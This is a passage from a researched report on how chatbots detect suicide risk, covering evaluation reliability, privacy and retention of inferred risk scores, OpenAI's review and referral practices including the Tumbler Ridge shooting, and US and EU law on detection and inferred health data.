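The LLM judges were less reliable on the most serious failures. Of 106 ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed in the worst category, the judges missed between 16 and 24 (15 to 23%). Across 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, GPT-4o missed a "high potential for harm" rating 61 times and wrongly gave one 53 times, so its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. An average score can therefore be roughly right for comparing chatbots, but a judge may well be wrong when it rates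 a particular conversation as safe.

The simulated users were less convincing. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave them a median rating of 4 for how realistically they presented their problems but 3 for how realistically they communicated. The suicide risk that clinicians saw matched the level in the user's instructions 72% of the time, and in most mismatches they saw less risk than the instructions specified. Openness about that risk matched only 37% of the time, and random guessing among the three levels would match about a third of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a simulated user instructed to be guarded will behave that way with the chatbot.

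Belli and colleagues have since improved the simulation. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks. The newer ones write shorter messages and can leave if the chatbot isn't helping. Many did, apparently out of frustration. A cold or repetitive reply can now drive a simulated user away, although nobody knows whether a real person would leave at the same point.

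The number of user profiles also rose from 10 to 100, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 with no risk. The designers assigned other characteristics, such as isolation and financial stress, randomly and independently, although these problems often occur together in real life. Each conversation starts afresh, so VERA-MH can't test whether a chatbot makes good use of safety notes from earlier chats.

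Simulated patients also tend to resemble one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared language models' answers to standard questionnaires with those of real people who had the same total scores. Real people's answers were 2.1 to 3.8 times as diverse as those GPT-4o gave when playing patients from published simulators.

The models also spread symptoms too evenly. One simulated patient scored about 9 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression. The typical model reported 7.6 of the symptoms, while real people with similar totals reported 5.7 but were troubled by some of them more often. A chatbot tested on patients with many mild symptoms may be unprepared for someone who sleeps and eats normally but thinks about death every day.

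Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic with information from real chats. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' conversations and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that two of the companies being tested helped shape the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the developer interfaces that most evaluators use. Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026, which would let other researchers check its choices.

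Even a perfect judge of realistic conversations would assess only the text. Morrin argues that researchers should also measure what happens to people afterwards, such as whether they become more certain of a false belief, feel an urge to keep chatting or sleep worse. Users could agree to donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. In the tests described here, the closest thing to such evidence is the comment from the Ash user whose urge to self-harm had passed.

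## Who sees the inferences and where they go

Someone who tells a chatbot that they can't sleep and have stopped seeing friends has chosen to share those two facts. If the input-analysis stage then labels the conversation "possibly suicidal", the company also holds an inference that the user never stated and may not know about. Because risk is so rare on a general chatbot, most such labels would be wrong unless further checks removed the false alarms.

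Privacy controls mostly cover what people have typed. A user can delete a message or decide not to send it, but usually can't see or correct the labels a chatbot assigns to them. Those labels are much easier to misuse than the conversations, because someone can search a list of high-scoring accounts in seconds, while reading a year of chats takes hours. Inferences can also go well beyond the user's words. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models inferred sensitive personal attributes from innocuous text with up to 85% accuracy, even when people had tried to anonymise their writing.

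OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists in detail the data the company collects, including prompts, device identifiers and times of use. The list does not include labels derived from those data, although the policy's stated purposes include preventing harm and estimating age. In a section on state privacy law, OpenAI writes, "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." In ordinary English, that statement is hard to reconcile with estimating whether someone is suicidal, though its terms have narrower meanings in law.

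### From the message to the log

The message reaches the company's servers along with account details, and a classifier turns it into a score. Companies often keep records of what they flag, although the system could discard the score after acting on it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the company's systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore hold a score for up to five years after deleting the text that produced it. If a user then said that the flagged passage came from a novel, there would be no text for the user to cite or a reviewer to recheck.

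Disclosing suicidal thoughts may not violate the usage policy, so these periods may not apply. The help page lists no separate period for scores from the classifier behind Claude's crisis banner.

A flag can also override a user's choice about training. ConductAtlas compared successive versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 lets people opt out of having their chats used to train models, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. The exception makes technical sense because a detector needs real examples of rare dangers. But people who opted out because they expected to discuss something painful may be among those most affected.

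OpenAI and Anthropic normally remove a chat from their systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. OpenAI's exceptions include content banned for breaking its policies, data it must keep by law, and data it has already separated from the user's account. Deleting a chat from Claude doesn't remove its influence from models that Anthropic has already trained.

Governments can ask for whatever data the company keeps. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. In the first half of 2026, content requests nearly doubled to 146 and emergency requests rose to 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are small for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

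### Who reads the conversation, and who hears about it

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when classifiers, reasoning models or blocklists flag possible violence, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Banned users can appeal.

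Context helps the reviewer recognise a joke or a short story, but the reviewer may have to read many messages that no classifier flagged in order to dismiss one false alarm.

The table shows when OpenAI may tell someone outside the company.

| What OpenAI detects | Who may hear about it | What happens first |
|---|---|---|
| Possible acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | The parent | Human review |
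| Violence-related violations by a teenager with a linked account | The parent | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account |
| A serious suicide concern about an adult who has named a trusted contact | The trusted contact | A warning to the user, then human review |
| An imminent and credible risk to other people | The police | Human review and a deeper investigation |

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the alert about deactivated accounts dates from July 2026, and OpenAI is working on a similar one for accounts it pauses. In cases of acute distress, parents receive only the information they need to support the teenager's safety, not the conversation itself, a limit that matters most when a parent is contributing to the distress.

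Adults can name one trusted contact, who must also be an adult and accept the role within a week. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the situation, ideally in under an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user gets no warning, nobody reviews the conversation for this purpose or notifies the contact.

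The contact learns from the alert only that suicide came up in a worrying way and that the system may have misread the conversation. Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but it means the contact can't tell whether the user is in crisis or, for example, writing a novel. They have to ask the user, as OpenAI intends. The feature can't help people who have nobody to name as a contact, who may need it most.

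OpenAI says it offers help inside the chat when an adult seems suicidal and has no trusted contact. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The referral criteria it published in April 2026 likewise mention only harm to others. Teenagers may be an exception, since Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal minor was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents.

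Treating threats to others differently from self-harm is reasonable. A threat endangers someone who never agreed to the chatbot's privacy rules, while a police visit can frighten or endanger the suicidal person it is meant to help. But OpenAI's privacy policy already allows it to share data with the authorities to protect users' safety, so the company could start reporting self-harm without changing that clause.

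### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before dying by suicide. OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

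The flagged chats described gun violence. OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to a TechCrunch article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). They decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the activity had not met the company's criteria for an imminent threat.

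So the detector worked, and the failure came when people decided what to do with the flag. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the shooter got around the ban by opening a second account. A ban also stops the company from monitoring someone it considers dangerous, unless it recognises their next account.

Later that month, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the banned account. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and got no answer.

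Solomon then asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether it should go to the police, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He said Altman had told him that the reassessments had already begun. They were possible only because OpenAI had kept the flagged material. A message that was flagged but not reported under one rule can therefore be reported months later under another, when the user may have forgotten the conversation.

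The shooter's chats, which OpenAI had judged too ambiguous to show the police, have since become the subject of several legal disputes. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By 5 December, a California judge had ordered the public release of the shooter's communications with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

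The Tumbler Ridge case alone can't show whether OpenAI should report more people or where its threshold for reporting should be. The case became known because it ended in killing, and nobody outside the company knows how many people wrote similar things and harmed no one.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. The company gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown by place or outcome (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*), so readers can't tell how many referrals prevented violence and how many sent police to someone harmless. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data for the second half of 2026. The most useful addition would be the share of mistaken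 referrals.

### Three disputes over who gets the data

In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans released Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the Twitter posts of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found phrases such as "hate myself". The people whose posts it scanned hadn't agreed to this and didn't know who was receiving alerts about them. With only a few thousand subscribers, it scanned more than a million accounts. The posts were public, but critics argued that picking out someone's worst moments was different from reading their feed, and that a stalker or bully could subscribe as easily as a friend. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days.

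ChatGPT's trusted contacts avoid the worst of this, since the user chooses the recipient. Radar let the recipient choose whom to watch.

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, had shared anonymised data from its crisis conversations with Loris, a company it had founded. The data helped Loris develop the customer-service software it sold. Crisis Text Line argued that it had removed identifying details and disclosed the sharing in its terms, but within days it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Removing identifying details addressed only part of the objection, because people who texted in a crisis had not expected their words to help a company sell software. Agreeing to long terms of service during a crisis is also weak evidence of consent.

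Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 raised the question of what happens to users' data when a chatbot company is sold. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

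That exclusion depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If its records wrongly class a 15-year-old as an adult, that child's conversations will presumably go to the buyer. Users of other chatbots face a similar risk, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy policies allow the companies to transfer personal data in a bankruptcy.

### Whether people hold back

If people know that a chatbot may report them, some may stop confiding in it, and the developer would have trouble noticing. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of suicidal disclosures. If a new alert feature leads a fifth of the users who would disclose suicidal thoughts to say nothing, the classifier will catch only 72% of those who would otherwise have spoken (0.9 × 0.8), but its measured recall will still be 90%.

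There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. In a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people answer personal questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person did. This suggests that human review makes people less open, although a person controlling the interview is more intrusive than one who might read a transcript later.

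Kwesi and colleagues tested nine privacy controls with 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant saw four of the controls and rated how having each one, compared with not having it, would change their willingness to use a new chatbot for emotional support and how protected they would feel. The table compares each control with the ability to delete a conversation. An odds ratio below 1 means people tended to rate the control less favourably than deletion.

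| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Feeling protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07* | 1.11* |
| Keep a chat out of the history | 0.71* | 0.62 |
| Use the chatbot without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Control whether chats are private or shareable | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Turn memory off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Require an extra login check | 0.40 | 1.05* |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
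| Process messages only on the device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from deletion.

If a person had a 50% chance of giving deletion at least a certain rating, an odds ratio of 0.25 would mean a 20% chance of giving on-device processing at least that rating. On-device processing could be less attractive than deletion and still better than no control, so the ratio doesn't show that it put people off.

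People seem to have preferred the controls they understood. Of those shown the deletion control, 46% had already used it in emotional conversations, compared with 4% of those shown on-device processing. On-device processing confused 33 participants, including one who thought it let them continue a chat on another device. The training opt-out may instead have scored poorly because it alerted some people to a use of their chats they hadn't considered.

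About one in six participants doubted that any control gave real protection. One participant feared that being too honest about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". But none of the nine controls dealt with risk scores, human review or alerts, so the study can't show how much these deter people. It also measured what people said about an imaginary chatbot, and it excluded anyone who already avoided chatbots because of privacy worries.

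Reassurance can also be harmful. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people given more control over their data disclose more and end up at greater risk. A deletion button could have this effect if it leaves a safety score on file for years.

### Ways to limit the exposure

The simplest protection is to score a message, act on the result and delete the score. This works for a crisis banner, which needs no record of why it appeared. Deleting the score protects users less if the company keeps the conversation, because anyone who obtains the text can run another classifier over it.

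A classifier on the user's own device can show a helpline without sending its result anywhere. This is technically realistic, since Mila's small suicide-prevention classifier already runs on an ordinary processor. However, running the classifier locally keeps only the inference private. If the chatbot's main model runs in a data centre, the message itself must still be sent there.

Short retention limits what a hacker, court or buyer can obtain, but a developer may not be free to choose it. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, according to a help page quoted in lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, so a therapy app built on one of these models can't promise that a conversation disappears as soon as it ends.

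Separating safety data from advertising matters more now that ChatGPT shows personalised ads to people on its Free and Go plans. An ad system with data on who is lonely or desperate could exploit those people, even if nobody designed it to. Anthropic avoids the problem by keeping Claude free of ads. A company that sells ads but wants to keep them out of distressing conversations can't separate the two completely, because its ad system needs some signal that a conversation is distressing. The safest signal would be an instruction to show no ad, with no reason attached and no record kept. Personalisation calls for the same caution, because a stored label could influence harmless conversations for months.

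Companies can often publish totals for research without showing outsiders individual chats, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they gave Transluce anonymised patterns. Totals for small groups need extra care, because a count of suicidal users in one village could identify someone.

Of these measures, only telling the user lets them correct a mistake. A user who learns of a flag before a human reads the chat can explain, for example, that the words came from a song. OpenAI gives this kind of notice for trusted contacts but describes none for reviews of possible violence, where a warning might prompt a dangerous person to switch to another service. That risk is a good reason to delay the notice in some cases, but a weaker reason never to tell people whom a reviewer has cleared.

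The best argument against deleting everything is that nobody could then check whether the system works. The audit of Ash found the classifier's 80 missed cases only because Slingshot AI had kept the conversations and users had agreed to share them. Checking whether a detector makes more mistakes with one dialect than another also requires records, and often sensitive information about who wrote them. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, privacy risks also limit companies' assessments of suicide risk, which already predict poorly.

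But a company can measure errors with a sample of messages, without keeping a permanent file on everyone. Finding about 100 messages with signs of suicide risk would take 200,000 random messages. Even if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent only one message, that would be one in 4,500 of the week's messages. The company could ask users for consent, although those who agreed might not be typical. It could also keep the sample away from its advertising and enforcement teams and delete it after the audit. To investigate a particular failure, such as the one before Tumbler Ridge, it would still need records of the cases that reviewers had considered serious. There are few enough of these cases to keep the records under strict rules, with the original words beside every score.

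## What the law requires and forbids

Some laws require chatbot companies to look for signs of suicide risk, and others restrict what they may infer about users' health or emotions. Both kinds can apply to the same message. If a user writes that they want to die, a companion app in California must refer them to a crisis service. In Germany, the company also needs a legal basis for analysing the message as evidence of the user's health.

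### Duties to detect in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a "companion chatbot", a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. SB 243 exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but a company would find it hard to claim that exemption for a chatbot in which many people confide.

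New York's law is narrower. It took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot has to do all three, so one that never asks about emotions unprompted may fall outside the law.

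| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must detect | Expressions of suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| What must follow | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
| What the company must publish or report | Its protocol now, and annual figures from 1 July 2027 | No annual report |
| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | The state attorney general |

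Neither law sets a minimum recall or a threshold, and neither requires the company to alert the police or a relative. They differ in how they treat missed cases. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires "reasonable efforts" to detect risk, and the duty to refer someone begins "upon detection". California's law requires a protocol that provides a referral "if the user expresses" suicidal thoughts. A lawyer for an injured user could argue that every missed disclosure breaks the Californian law, while the company would reply that it only has to maintain a protocol. Losing that argument could be expensive for the company, because an injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

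SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. A company might cite the Columbia scale or a classifier that clinicians have tested, but an untested list of keywords would be hard to defend.

Readers will learn little about detection accuracy from the annual reports. Companies must describe their protocols and say how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but not how many of those were false alarms or how many cases they missed. In the earlier example of a million messages, a company that showed a referral for every flag would report 31,435 referrals. A company with a much more precise detector might report 900 and help just as many people.

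### New rules for minors

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York then adopted stronger protections for minors.

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Companion chatbot operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Age assurance will usually rely on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store. For web users, California's proposed rules would accept facial analysis or a government ID, but not a user's own statement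 of their age. Eichen and Leong don't mention predictions based on a user's chats, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's age prediction would be enough.

Most of the other duties begin on 1 July 2027. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives them a choice. If an operator determines that a child's suicide or self-harm is a credible and imminent threat, it must do at least one of two things:

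- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child
- give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. The same record-keeping duty applies after an alert about an imminent threat. The operator therefore cannot delete every conversation immediately.

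The timing also seems to leave a gap in the rules for known minors. On 1 January 2027, SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for them, which include break reminders every three hours, but the replacements don't apply until July. SB 243's crisis protocol will still cover users of every age in the meantime.

A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers nearly any general chatbot and prohibits 12 kinds of features for minors. One is using information about a user's health, well-being or personal life that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

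A 15-year-old might tell a chatbot on Monday that they want to die, then ask on Wednesday who could take over their dog. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant to connect such messages. California's law turns off ordinary memory for children by default but exempts information needed for their safety, while New York's law has no such exemption. A company could argue that a background safety check isn't a companion feature, but the text of New York's law gives that argument little support. New York's prohibition also applies to adults until the company has established that they aren't minors.

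The law also prohibits unsolicited questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Asking the 15-year-old on Wednesday whether they are thinking about suicide could arguably break this rule, even though New York's older law still requires reasonable efforts to detect and address the risk. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, so cautious companies may stop asking such questions.

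The federal government may challenge some state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to do so, but Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order cannot override state law the way an act of Congress can.

### When the EU's AI Act covers emotion

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The meaning of typed words is not one of these characteristics, so a classifier that labels the typed message "I'm furious" as anger falls outside the definition.

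Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the restrictions on emotion recognition do not cover emotions inferred from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. They do cover emotions inferred from keystrokes, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

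| What the system analyses | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| The words of a typed message | No |
| Typing rhythm, to infer stress | Probably |
| A transcript of speech, using only the words | Probably not |
| Pitch, pace and pauses, to infer sadness | Yes |
| A voice, to detect physical fatigue | No |

Lawyers can disagree about several borderline cases. Distress might be an emotion, a mood or a symptom of illness, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines don't distinguish mood from emotion. Scoring suicide risk from someone's voice could also count as emotion recognition because the definition includes intentions.

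The law is harder to apply to chatbots that process sound directly, because a model might respond more gently to a trembling voice without any separate emotion classifier. The developer could argue that the model's purpose is conversation, while a regulator could answer that adapting to the user's feelings is one of its purposes.

The definition of biometric data is also open to argument. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the term to data that can uniquely identify someone. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition, but the Act's introductory recitals refer to the GDPR. A company whose system measures tone of voice but can't identify the speaker might therefore claim that the system isn't covered.

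Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly in its guidelines, which don't allow general monitoring of stress at work or workplace systems meant to detect burnout or depression. An employer would probably break the law by offering staff a well-being chatbot designed to detect distress from their voices, even if the employer meant to help them.

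Whether the prohibition on inferring emotions at work covers typed messages is less certain than the Commission's guidelines suggest. The article containing the prohibition refers to inferring emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission bases the limit to biometric data on the recitals and the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU Court of Justice could read the prohibition more broadly.

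Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses such a system has had to inform the people exposed to it, and chatbot developers have had to make clear that users are dealing with AI unless that is obvious. A voluntary code helps companies follow some of the Act's transparency rules, but not these two. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that for these, companies have to look to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

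The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

One prohibition also applies to typed text. An AI system may not exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot may estimate that a user is desperate and in debt in order to protect them, but using that estimate to push them into a ruinous loan could be illegal.

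### Inferred health data

A system that the AI Act does not prohibit may still break the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The company also needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, as it would for any personal data.

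A message such as "my depression is back" is clearly health data. A risk score is a less obvious case because the user never supplied it, but the Court of Justice has interpreted the rules broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to appear online. A declaration could name the official's spouse or partner, and so indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. The court ruled that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same protection as data that state it.

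Two later rulings make it harder to argue that a score is too unreliable to count as protected data. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, it ruled that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. A flag that wrongly marks someone as suicidal would therefore probably count as health data too.

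Lawyers still disagree about when chat messages count as health data. On a broad view, any possible clue to someone's health is enough, so nearly every long chat would qualify, including one about low-salt recipes. On a narrower view, ordinary messages become health data only when a company analyses them to learn about someone's health. Messages run through a suicide classifier would count even on the narrower view, because the classifier is built to assess health.

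The exceptions fit chatbots imperfectly:

| Exception | Difficulty for a general chatbot |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Users can refuse or withdraw it, and a message about a friend contains the friend's data |
| Vital interests | Applies only if the person can't consent, physically or legally |
| Health care | Requires a professional bound by secrecy, or someone with a similar duty |
| Substantial public interest | Needs a basis in EU or national law |

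Explicit consent is probably the safest legal basis for routinely scoring users' messages, although it leaves out people who refuse. In Germany, a parent normally has to consent for a child under 16 if an online service relies on consent. Under the GDPR's recitals, parental consent shouldn't be necessary for counselling services offered directly to children, but a general chatbot may not qualify as one. The vital-interests exception could cover an emergency call for a user who has lost consciousness, but it is a poor basis for scoring everyone's messages because most users can answer a request for consent.

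The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline is almost certainly too minor to count, but closing someone's account or sending the police might count. Human review takes a decision outside this rule only if the reviewer exercises real judgement. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Courts might treat a suicide-risk score the same way if reviewers nearly always followed it. The company would then need the user's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, along with safeguards for the user.

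Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most businesses since March 2024, deals with inferences more directly. Its definition of consumer health data includes mental health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning, and its definition of "collect" includes "infer". A company needs consent to collect such data unless it must do so to provide a product or service the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

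Whether a suicide check is "necessary" for a chatbot is debatable. A company could argue that a chatbot needs one to be safe, while a user who only wanted help with an email could argue that they never requested it. The act's exemption for detecting fraud, harassment and illegal activity doesn't mention suicide. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law, so courts may have to settle the question.

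### One system in California and Germany

Suppose a company offers adults a companion chatbot that scores typed messages for suicide risk and users' voices for distress. A user types "I don't want to be alive any more". The next day, the user says "I'm fine" in a slow, flat voice.

| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the typed message | SB 243 requires a way to respond to such statements | Outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, but the GDPR's rules on health data apply |
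| Scoring the voice | Not specifically required | Probably emotion recognition, and subject to the GDPR |
| Showing a helpline | Required after the typed message | Allowed, but neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires it |
| Telling the user about the voice analysis | Privacy law requires notice of the data collected | The AI Act requires notice by the first exposure |

In California, the typed message clearly triggers SB 243, so the company must refer the user to a crisis service. The spoken "I'm fine" doesn't express suicidal thoughts, and a flat tone alone probably doesn't either. A company that counted the voice score towards its "evidence-based methods" would also need evidence that the score works. That evidence is limited because tone of voice adds little to the words.

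California's privacy law treats data that a company collects and analyses about someone's health as sensitive. Users can limit some uses of this data, but regulations allow uses that are reasonably necessary to protect people's physical safety. The right to limit applies only to sensitive data that a company processes to infer characteristics about someone. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't process sensitive data for that purpose probably refers to this rule. It is debatable whether a suicide score "infers characteristics" or merely protects someone's safety.

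An older California law prohibits using voice stress patterns to determine whether someone is telling the truth unless that person has consented in writing beforehand. The law doesn't seem to cover a general distress score, but a system that used a speaker's flat tone to decide that "I'm fine" was a lie would come much closer to falling under it.

In Germany, the company should get explicit consent before scoring the typed message. German law also allows private organisations to process health data when this is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest that outweighs the person's own interests. Preventing suicide is in the public interest, but screening every user's messages may not be strictly necessary if a chatbot can respond to a disclosure without a separate score. If the user refuses consent, the company could turn the classifier off and rely on the main model. Some of the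 legal problem would remain, because the main model also processes health data when someone describes suicidal thoughts.

The voice score needs consent too, as well as the notice the AI Act requires, and the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. If the user's employer provided the chatbot, the voice analysis would probably be illegal even with consent. The AI Act's prohibition, as the Commission interprets it, would not cover the typed score, but employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so their consent might not be valid under the GDPR.

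A German company that left detection out of its chatbot would still face some legal risk. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. A bereaved family could argue that a companion chatbot with no way to recognise a suicidal user was defective.

The company could reduce its legal risk in Germany and California by scoring only the words, asking German users for consent, showing a helpline when the score is high and then deleting the score. In California, it would have to keep an anonymous count of referrals for its annual report. If it later admitted children there, it would also have to keep the conversations that SB 1119 covers. Leaving out the voice score would reduce accuracy only slightly and avoid most of the AI Act's requirements.
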